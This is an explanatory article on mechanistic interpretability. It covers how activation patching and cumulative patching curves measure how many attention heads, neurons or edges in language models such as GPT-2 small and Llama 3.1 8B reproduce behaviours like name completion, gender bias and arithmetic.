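# How many components are needed to reproduce a behaviour: cumulative patching curves and the sparsity of mechanisms in large language models

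## What are a model's components, and how does patching test them?

A cumulative patching curve measures how many of a language model's internal parts are needed to reproduce one behaviour. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words and pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. Hundreds or thousands of parts contribute to those scores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these parts do. They pick a behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and rank the parts by their effect on it. They then swap the parts in or out in growing numbers and plot how much of the behaviour each number accounts for. A curve that nearly reaches its full height after a handful of parts indicates that those few produce most of the behaviour, while a slow climb indicates that many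 parts share it.

### A transformer as a running sum

The models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, although *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Patching requires access to a model's internals, so academic researchers mostly use models whose weights are public. The standard model for this work is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards, with about 117 million parameters.

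A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and then carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them, so at any depth a token's vector is its original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

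Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. It gives a weight to every token up to the current one, averages vectors computed from those tokens using these weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's stream. An MLP block works on each token's vector separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a number from the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result. According to Elhage and colleagues, a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

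GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. After the last layer, the vector at the final token is a sum of 157 terms: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. A final matrix turns this sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. This description is slightly idealised because the model rescales the vector before applying the matrix (layer normalisation), but it is close enough that researchers routinely use it.

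Every component takes the running total as its input, so it receives the output of every earlier component. An edge is one such connection, from the output of one component to the input of a later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and counting them by type gives the same total. A head has three separate inputs (the query and the key, which set its weights, and the value, which supplies the content), so each earlier component connects to it three times. That makes 31,320 edges into heads, plus 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output.

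Researchers can also patch smaller units than heads and blocks, such as the single neurons and sparse autoencoder features that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role, and it need not correspond to any one neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Here, "component" means any part of the model on which researchers can intervene separately, including all of these units. The choice of unit affects any percentage, since one head is 0.7 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads and one edge is 0.003 per cent of its edges.

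### One pair of prompts, worked through

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification, as a test case for GPT-2 small. The task works well for this because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score, and because researchers can vary the names, places and objects, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes.

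A patching experiment needs a second prompt besides the clean one. Here the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should be completed with "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023) used the same kind of swap in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The two prompts have the same length and grammar and differ in one name. The model's computations about English, shops, or the next word being a name should be much the same for both, so the comparison isolates what depends on who is giving the drink. It can't detect components that behave the same on both prompts. For example, patching a component that only registers that some name occurs twice would change nothing.

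Activation patching takes three runs of the model. Researchers first run the clean prompt and store the activations (the values that the components output). Next, they run the corrupted prompt and record the logits. Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored clean value and let all the later parts of the model recompute from there.

Researchers usually score the result by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The logits below are invented, but the clean difference is of a realistic size, since Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 examples.

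| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11.5 | 14.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, one head set to its clean value | 12.3 | 13.9 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Clean prompt, the same head set to its corrupted value | 14.7 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The last column puts each difference on a scale where the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1:

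score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

For the third row this is (−1.6 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 1.4 / 7.0 = 0.2, so the head accounts for a fifth of the difference between the two runs. When researchers apply the formula to a set of components, they call the result the set's faithfulness, meaning the share of the full model's behaviour that the set reproduces. In practice they compute it over hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs. In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define a behaviour by its dataset, and warn that a result on one dataset may not hold on another.

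Probabilities are easier to grasp, but logits suit patching better because each component adds its output to a running sum. A component that always adds one more to the logit for "Mary" than to the logit for "John" raises the difference by one, whatever the rest of the model is doing. Its effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

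However, a patch can raise this score without restoring any information about who gave what to whom. With the invented numbers, a patch that only removed the model's preference between the two names would move the difference from −3 to 0 and score 3/7, or 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some heads shift the difference towards the wrong answer, so a set that leaves them out can exceed the full model's score of 1.

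### Is this part enough, or is it needed?

The third and fourth rows of the table show two different tests of the same head. Putting clean values into the corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted values into the clean run, often called noising, tests whether the behaviour needs the component. In the example, denoising the head restores 20 per cent and noising it removes 10 per cent. The two figures can differ because the tests measure different things.

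Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a toy network in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C affects the output. If C needs both A and B to be right, restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of them to be right, restoring A alone fully restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone does no harm, because B is still right. Real models also have this kind of redundancy. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents patching to non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere in the model. That inference fails in the first case, where patching A from the clean run into the corrupted run has no effect even though A holds half of what C requires.

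A component's position in the network also affects how much of a behaviour patching it restores. In their other example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, patching in the neuron's clean output restores the behaviour completely, even though the head is indispensable in normal operation, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect. In the extreme case, patching the entire residual stream at the last token after the last layer restores any behaviour perfectly, but researchers learn nothing from it about which components produced the behaviour.

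A count of components means little unless one knows the direction of the patching. Restoring a behaviour requires only a cross-section of the mechanism, a set of points through which all the relevant information passes. Keeping the behaviour while corrupting everything else requires the mechanism from end to end. In the Nobel example, Heimersheim and Nanda count two connections for restoring the behaviour and three for keeping it.

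Ablation is the broader term for replacing an activation with an uninformative value. That value may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's own value on a corrupted prompt. The last option is the same operation as corrupted-into-clean patching. The choice of value can change the results considerably.

### Circuits, and why their size matters

A circuit is a subset of components and edges that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. To test one, they run the model on the clean prompt while ablating everything outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues write this out edge by edge. Let i be 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it, let z be the output that the earlier component produces in the current run, and let z′ be its output on the corrupted prompt. Each component then receives

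input = sum over its incoming edges of [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

If the circuit contains every edge, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and if it contains none, it amounts to the corrupted run. The same faithfulness formula therefore applies, with the circuit's logit difference in place of the patched one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same ratio and assigns zero to the model with all components ablated. Wang and colleagues instead report faithfulness as the plain gap between circuit and model, so a smaller number is better.

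Patching the edges between components allows finer claims than patching whole components. Overwriting a head's output changes what every later component receives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise path patching, which changes only what travels along chosen routes, to test whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. They also note that localisation identifies which parts matter for a behaviour but not what those parts compute.

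Faithfulness is informative only together with circuit size, because the full network is also a circuit, and it scores 1 by construction but explains nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components more impressive than recovering 90 per cent with 10 per cent. Hanna and colleagues aimed to recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its edges, which is roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

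Such targets rest on the assumption that language models carry out their capabilities through small subnetworks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treat this as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. Much of the appeal of circuit research depends on it. A person can study twenty heads one at a time and hope to understand how they fit together, but picking out a circuit saves hardly any work if the behaviour depends a little on every head and every neuron. If the preference for "Mary" were spread evenly over the 144 heads, the top 14 would account for about a tenth of it, whereas if it were concentrated, they might account for nearly all of it. A cumulative curve shows where between these extremes a behaviour falls.

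Researchers have to patch sets of components together to measure that curve, because adding up single-component scores, like the 0.2 in the table, will not produce it. Two heads that can each reproduce the behaviour alone may score 1 each and still only 1 together, and two heads that depend on each other may score 0 each and 1 together. The single-component scores can at most determine the order in which components are added to the set.

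## How is a cumulative patching curve built, and how is a number read from it?

Single-component scores supply an order, and the curve comes from patching larger and larger sets in that order. With the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small as the components, the procedure has six steps:

1. Score each head by patching it on its own, and average the score over many prompt pairs.
2. Rank the heads by score.
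3. Patch the top head, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on, and compute the faithfulness of each set from an actual run of the model.
4. Plot faithfulness against k, the number of heads in the set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random sets of the same sizes.
6. Draw the final curve from prompts that played no part in the ranking.

Averaging matters in step 1 because the result from a single prompt pair can reflect quirks of that pair. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit whatever the sentence, when the whole logit difference is only about 3. The bias cancels if every pair also appears with the names swapped. Averaging can also hide components that matter for only some prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found a few components that had a real effect for only one name,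 and such components rank low once other names enter the average.

The random sets are needed for comparison because, if any ten heads restored most of the behaviour, the top ten doing so would be no evidence that the behaviour is concentrated. Fresh prompts are needed because some heads score well partly by chance on the prompts used for ranking, and reusing those prompts for the curve would inflate the measured faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues keep separate prompts for ranking, tuning and testing, and their private test set for indirect object identification uses names and objects that appear in none of the public prompts.

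Curves for different kinds of component need a common unit on the horizontal axis. Mueller and colleagues convert everything into edges. A head or MLP block counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron counts as a small fraction of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition on the same benchmark, also uses this rule. The rule makes circuits of whole components look large, because including one head adds every edge that leaves it to the count.

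### Scoring thousands of components at once

Exact scoring takes one run per component for every prompt pair. That is manageable for 144 heads, slow for 32,491 edges and impractical for neurons in a large model. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron once per token, which gives 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. A neural network's gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each internal value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields this rate for every activation. Nanda multiplies it by the size of the change that a patch would make:

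estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the logit difference

Here the gradient comes from the corrupted run, and two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 when scoring every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges and pruned the lowest-scoring ones. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), recovered known circuits better than the earlier automated methods on average across their tasks.

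The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two prompts. According to Nanda, this works fairly well for small activations, such as a head's output, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Overestimates do little harm, because researchers can actually patch the top-ranked components and discard those that don't matter. Underestimates are worse, because a component with a large effect but a tiny estimated score ranks too low for anyone to check.

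Saturation is one cause of such false negatives. Suppose an attention weight depends on a head's input through an S-shaped (sigmoid) function, and the input is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the input lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the function is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so a straight-line estimate from the clean run predicts a drop of only 0.02.

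To deal with this, Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the example, five evenly spaced points (−0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6) give an average slope of 0.097 and an estimated drop of 0.78, close to the true 0.88. In the real method, the points are blends of the two prompts' embeddings, from which the model computes everything else. Hanna and colleagues also found that five points were enough. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on knowledge editing in language models, uses EAP-IG because plain gradients tend to give circuits that lack important intermediate components.

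Kramár and colleagues handle saturation differently in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. They recompute the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. They also correct for cancellation, which can occur when a component's direct effect on the output opposes its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent puts it at −0.99 and the total at 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results, because an accidental cancellation is unlikely to occur in all of them. The benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompt pairs, since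 cancellation tends to be specific to one pair.

The ranking can still miss components with large effects, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the list. From the results they compute an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect of any of those components.

### Top-k, greedy and exhaustive selection

Even perfectly accurate scores for single components don't necessarily give the best sets. Mueller and colleagues compared exact edge patching with EAP-IG on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 means that the circuits match the full model at every size, random circuits scored 0.72, those from exact patching 0.49, and those from EAP-IG 0.02. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also point out that measuring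 each edge separately may poorly predict what happens when many edges change together.

Trying every set would avoid the problem, but there are too many of them. Choosing 10 heads from 144 gives about 7.7 × 10^14 possible sets, which would take about 24 years to test at a million sets per second. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that choosing the best subset is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

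Vig and colleagues compared two shortcuts. Top-k selection takes the k heads with the largest individual effects, which requires 144 measurements. Greedy selection starts with the best single head, then repeatedly measures every remaining head in combination with those already chosen and adds the one that brings the largest further gain. Finding ten heads this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 measurements. The extra measurements help when heads overlap. If two heads do the same job, top-k takes both, while greedy selection chooses a different head in place of the second because the second adds no gain. Neither method reliably finds two heads that have an effect only in combination. Greedy selection was too slow for neurons even in GPT-2, so they added neurons by top-k in blocks of 96.

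Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value if adding an element never lowers the value and an element adds less the more the set already contains. This guarantee does not cover patching. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that their measure violates both conditions, though they find that it behaves enough like one that meets them for greedy selection to be useful.

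In work on edges, "greedy" often means a different procedure. Hanna and colleagues start at the model's output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far, without remeasuring any scores. This keeps every chosen edge connected to the output, whereas the top k edges may include some that aren't. They found this gave more faithful circuits than taking the top k edges. Mueller and colleagues saw little need for it except with one scoring method, so the advantage probably depends on how the scores are computed.

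Whatever the selection rule, a count read from a curve is an upper bound on the number of components needed. If the top 20 heads reach 90 per cent, a better search might still find a set of 12 that does. Heimersheim and Nanda remark that circuit researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest such set.

### Restoration, keep-only and removal curves

Researchers patch the top k components in step 3 in one of three ways. For a restoration curve, they start from the corrupted run and overwrite the top k components with their stored clean values. For a keep-only curve, they start from the clean prompt and ablate everything except the top k. For a removal curve, they also start from the clean prompt but ablate only the top k, which shows how much of the behaviour is lost as k grows.

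Restoration curves can make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is, because a restored component's clean value already contains the results of upstream computation that is not counted. Heimersheim and Nanda's Nobel example shows this.

Nanda patched the residual stream one layer and one position at a time on a version of the John and Mary prompts in which the gift is a bag. In the early layers, the information about who gives the bag is at the position of the name in the second clause. It moves around layers 7 and 8, and after that it is at the final position. The result at both ends is true by construction, because patching the name in the second clause before the first layer turns one prompt into the other, and the final position's vector after the last layer determines the logits. If the whole vector counts as one component, the restoration curve reaches 100 per cent at k = 1, although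 every layer in between contributes to the computation.

A keep-only set has to do the computing itself. In the formula by Hanna and colleagues, the value z that passes along a circuit edge is the component's output in the current run, not a stored clean value. If a late head is in the set but the earlier heads that it depends on are not, it receives corrupted inputs and produces a corrupted output. Three toy networks of three components each show how much this changes the count:

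| Toy network | Restoration: k to recover everything | Keep-only: k to preserve everything | Removal: k to lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain in which each component needs the one before it | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Three duplicates, any one of which is enough | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three independent components that each add a third | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The counts agree only in the additive case. Restoration curves can mislead in the chain case, because restoring the last link is enough to recover the whole behaviour. A steep removal curve is also weak evidence of having found the whole mechanism, because breaking one link of a chain loses the entire behaviour. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about real circuits, where performance is easy to reduce without ablating the full circuit.

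A published count therefore needs a label for the kind of curve it comes from, because ten heads on a restoration curve is a different finding from ten heads on a keep-only curve. The gender-bias curves of Vig and colleagues are restoration curves, whereas Hanna and colleagues use keep-only tests, as do Mueller and colleagues.

### Threshold count, area and effective number

The most common summary of a curve is its threshold count, the smallest k at which the curve reaches a stated level. Researchers rarely evaluate every k. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 100 edges in steps of 10, then larger circuits in steps of 100, so their counts are only as precise as those steps. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sorts the edges by attribution score and runs a binary search for the smallest set that reaches the target. This would take about 15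 tests for a model with as many edges as GPT-2 small.

An effective number summarises the spread of the individual effects without any curve:

effective number = (sum of effects)² / (sum of squared effects)

This quantity equals n when n components have equal effects, and 1 when only one component has an effect. Its reciprocal is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is.

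A constructed example shows how these figures can differ. Suppose 63 components contribute independently to a behaviour, so the effect of any set is the sum of its members' effects. One component has an effect of 0.4, another 0.2, another 0.1, and the remaining 60 have 0.005 each. The total is 0.7 + 60 × 0.005 = 1.

The top three components reach 70 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent takes another 20 per cent, or forty of the small components, so the threshold count rises to 43. The sum of the squared effects is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0015 = 0.2115, and the effective number is 1 / 0.2115, or about 4.7. The table compares these figures with those for 63 components with equal effects.

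| Summary | Three large effects and sixty small ones | 63 equal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 70 per cent | 3 | 45 |
| Components needed for 90 per cent | 43 | 57 |
| Area under the curve | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Effective number | 4.7 | 63 |

The first behaviour looks nearly as diffuse as the second if we use the 90 per cent count, but highly concentrated if we use the effective number. Both calculations are correct. The effective number gives small effects very little weight because it uses the sum of squares. The sixty small components supply 30 per cent of the behaviour but less than 1 per cent of that sum. The 90 per cent threshold falls in the middle of the long tail, where moving it slightly shifts the count by many components. Two curves can also cross, so that the behaviour with the lower count at one threshold has the higher count at another.

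The area under the curve avoids choosing a threshold. Mueller and colleagues define two area scores. With k now standing for the share of the model's edges in the circuit, and f(k) for the faithfulness of the circuit of that size,

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

circuit-model distance (CMD) = area between f(k) and the line f = 1

CPR is high for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD measures departure from the full model in either direction, so its best value is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does in that task, including what it does badly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses both scores.

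Mueller and colleagues compute the areas from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. The random circuits for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A curve would give the same values if it stayed at 0 until half of the edges were in the circuit and then rose in a straight line to 1 at the full model. So a random half of the edges seems to preserve almost none of the behaviour. If edges contributed independently, as in the constructed example, a random half would preserve about half of it. We would expect this shortfall if much of the behaviour runs through chains, because random ablation almost always breaks a chain somewhere.

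The area scores weight all circuit sizes equally, which is a drawback for questions about sparsity. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the score, and those with less than 1 per cent account for a hundredth. If one method finds a perfect circuit with 1 per cent of the edges and another needs 5 per cent, their CMDs differ by only about 0.04. The scores work well for comparing methods of finding circuits, which is what Mueller and colleagues built them for, but a threshold count is better at distinguishing a behaviour that needs 300 edges from one that needs 1,500.

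Scores can also depend on the choice of test prompts. Most barely change between the benchmark's public and private test sets. For example, the CPR of EAP-IG on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is 1.85 on one and 1.89 on the other. But on difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its CPR falls from 0.98 to 0.31, not far above the 0.25 of random circuits. Its CMD there is 0.22 on both sets, so it is hard to say why the CPR fell.

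### Why a curve can pass 100 per cent and fall back

A CPR of 1.85 means that these circuits have, on average, almost twice the full model's logit difference, since the area is the average height of the curve and the full model scores 1. The circuits can exceed the full model because they leave out components that work against the behaviour.

Take four independent components with effects of 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, which add up to 1. The order in which they enter depends on whether researchers rank them by signed score or by absolute size:

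| Components in the set | Signed ranking (0.7, 0.5, 0.2, −0.4) | Absolute ranking (0.7, 0.5, −0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The signed ranking puts the opposing component last, so the curve climbs to 140 per cent and drops back at the end. The absolute ranking puts it third, and the curve dips below the full model's level before recovering. Both curves end at 100 per cent because the complete set of components is the full model.

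In real models too, Vig and colleagues found that most heads contribute little to the effect they measured and that many reduce it. The results of Mueller and colleagues for exact edge patching on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small show how much the ranking rule matters. From the same edge scores, they build circuits for CPR by ranking signed values and circuits for CMD by ranking absolute values. The signed ranking gives a CPR of 2.30, while the absolute ranking gives a CMD of 0.02, which means that its curve stays very close to the full model at nearly all sizes. Hanna and colleagues prefer absolute scores because signed scores, although they would give circuits that perform better, would discard components that matter for their negative effect.

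Opposing components complicate all the summary figures. In the right-hand column of the table, the smallest k that reaches 90 per cent is 2, even though the curve falls below that level at three components and passes it again at four. A binary search is reliable only if the curve never falls, so here it may return the wrong crossing. The effective number is also misleading unless researchers compute it from absolute effects. Signed effects give 1² / 0.94 = 1.06 for the four components, as though one component did nearly everything, while absolute values give 1.8² / 0.94, or about 3.4.

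A set that reaches 100 per cent may therefore leave out components that oppose the behaviour. In the example, the two largest components overshoot, and a set with effects of 0.7 and 0.3 would match the full model exactly without including any opposing component. This is no problem if the aim is to find parts that can produce the right answer, but the opposing components should be counted if the aim is to explain how strongly the model prefers that answer, because they weaken that preference.

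## How few heads, neurons or connections have been enough?

Published counts range from a single attention head to about 100,000 edges. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted, which kind of curve they drew, and what they treated as 100 per cent. Each count is for one behaviour, not for predicting ordinary text.

### Gender bias in GPT-2 small

The oldest of these curves is the one that Vig and colleagues drew in 2020. They used sentences from Winobias, a dataset that tests for gender stereotypes about occupations. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model that associates nurses with women will tend to take "she" as the nurse and continue with "was caring", whereas "was screaming" would fit the farmer. The bias measure is the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of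 the one that follows it. Vig and colleagues then changed "she" to "he" and computed

total effect = (ratio with "he") / (ratio with "she") − 1

For GPT-2 small the average total effect is 0.25, so changing the pronoun raises the ratio by a quarter.

To find the heads behind this effect, they left "she" in the sentence but gave chosen heads the attention weights they have when the pronoun is "he". This produces a narrow kind of restoration curve, because the intervention changes which tokens a head attends to but not how it transforms the information from them. Changing the weights of 10 greedily selected heads matched the effect of changing those of all 144. The first six of the ten are in layers 4 and 5. A randomly initialised model showed no similar pattern, which suggests that training produces the concentration.

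The ten heads are compared with all 144 heads together, whose effect is smaller than the total effect because part of the pronoun's influence doesn't depend on attention weights. For instance, the vector for "he" may make "was caring" less likely whatever the occupation. Vig and colleagues measured this direct effect by changing the pronoun while holding every head's attention weights fixed, and found that the direct effect and the all-heads effect roughly add up to the total. In GPT-2 small the all-heads effect is the larger of the two, so the ten heads account for more than half of the 0.25, but not all of it.

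Vig and colleagues also selected their sentences in a way that favours a clear result. They dropped those with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160. Across all 160, the total effect is only 0.115. The finding still held on Winogender, a similar dataset, where about 4 per cent of the heads (roughly six) were enough.

In their second experiment, the "neurons" are single entries of a token's vector, not MLP neurons. They are taken at the embedding and after each of the 12 layers. In prompts of the form "The nurse said that", the patch gives entries at "nurse" the values they would have for "man". Patching 4% of the 9,984 entries (13 × 768), or about 400, matched the effect of patching all of them.

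However, an obvious set that is not much larger must reproduce the whole effect. Patching all 768 entries of the embedding, only 7.7 per cent of the total, turns "nurse" into "man" before the first layer. The set that Vig and colleagues found is also concentrated early in the model, with 57 per cent of its members in the embedding and the first layer. Their result shows that patching about half as many entries as a word vector contains is enough to make the model treat one word as another, but it gives little information about how the later layers turn that word into a biased prediction.

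The two experiments also differ in whether effects add up. For heads, the sum of the single effects was within about 11 per cent of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model tested. For the vector entries in GPT-2 small, the single effects sum to 4.0 and the joint effect is 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the entries work synergistically. The scale may explain part of this, because the score is a ratio of ratios. Suppose ten entries each multiply the bias ratio by 1.6. Each has an effect of 0.6, so the single effects sum to 6, but together the entries multiply the ratio by 1.6^10, or about 110, for an effect of 109. The ten effects would add exactly if they were measured by logit difference, which is the logarithm of such a ratio.

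### Twenty-six heads for choosing the right name

In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave the best-known count for GPT-2 small, a circuit of 26 heads for indirect object identification, the task of completing the John and Mary sentence. For the keep-only test, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with three different names, where nothing marks one name as the answer. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's average logit difference (3.10 against 3.56).

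This is a single point rather than a curve, because Wang and colleagues assembled the circuit by hand. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that affect it directly and then for the heads that feed those, rather than adding heads in order of a score until they reached a target.

The circuit's 26 heads are 18 per cent of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues give the share as 1.1 per cent because they count a head at each token position as a separate unit. The circuit includes each head only at the positions where it has a role, which for most of these heads means one or two words of the sentence.

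The circuit also relies on the MLP blocks, which neither percentage includes. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and found that 26 are enough when all 12 MLP blocks are left working. These blocks hold two-thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers.

The counts of 10 and 26 heads come from different tests, so they don't show that gender bias is the more concentrated behaviour. In the Winobias experiment, the other 134 heads kept working, and their attention weights could respond to whatever the patched heads had changed. In the name experiment, the other 118 heads supplied only averages, which makes that test much harder to pass with a small set of heads.

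### Five heads whose removal breaks arithmetic

Removal curves have given even smaller counts in much larger models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that whole capabilities depend on, and measured each capability by accuracy on standard benchmarks. Their models included Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, and they measured mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

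Testing heads one at a time would take 1,024 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead borrowed compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing for recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. They set the outputs of about 20 heads at a time to zero, recorded the accuracy, and repeated this for 100 different subsets. Then they fitted the model

accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of x_j over the heads j that were off

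Here x_j is the estimated effect of losing head j. With 100 measurements and 1,024 unknowns, many solutions fit equally well. The fitting method, Lasso, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of x_j, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative values rank highest. The approach assumes that few heads matter and that their effects are approximately additive.

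For one run on Llama 3.1 8B, the removal curve is:

| Heads removed | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Change in general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | – |
| 1 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 47.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 44.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 38.9 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 30.1 | −1.1 |

The drop in this run is steeper than average. Over three random seeds, removing the five top-ranked heads lowered performance by an average of 40.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points, so the ranking clearly matters. An exhaustive greedy search, which took 5,120 evaluations, found five heads whose removal lowered performance by 55.4 points. The ranking takes less compute but doesn't find the most damaging set.

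The last column of the table averages four benchmarks of common sense, reading, science questions and general knowledge. This average fell by at most 1.5 points. Five other models from the Llama and Qwen families showed the same pattern: their GSM8K scores fell by 22.8 to 60.5 points, and their general scores by at most 1.3 points.

A drop in accuracy on word problems could exaggerate the damage from removing heads, because one mistake in a chain of calculations makes the final answer wrong. If a problem takes four steps and the model still gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it gets only 41 per cent (0.8^4) of the answers right. But removing the same heads also lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark of bare calculations from 85.3 to 25.1 per cent, so compounding can't be the main explanation. The two most important heads also have a plausible role. Bair and colleagues note that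 Nikankin and colleagues had already traced both in 2024 and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

The effect of removing heads from Llama 3.1 8B varied more for other capabilities. Removing a single head cut the number of swear words the model produced on request by 82 per cent. On short programming problems, removing five heads lowered accuracy from 58.4 to 42.4 per cent, although removing the first made almost no difference. On questions about hazardous biology, removing five heads lowered accuracy only from 72.5 to 72.0 per cent.

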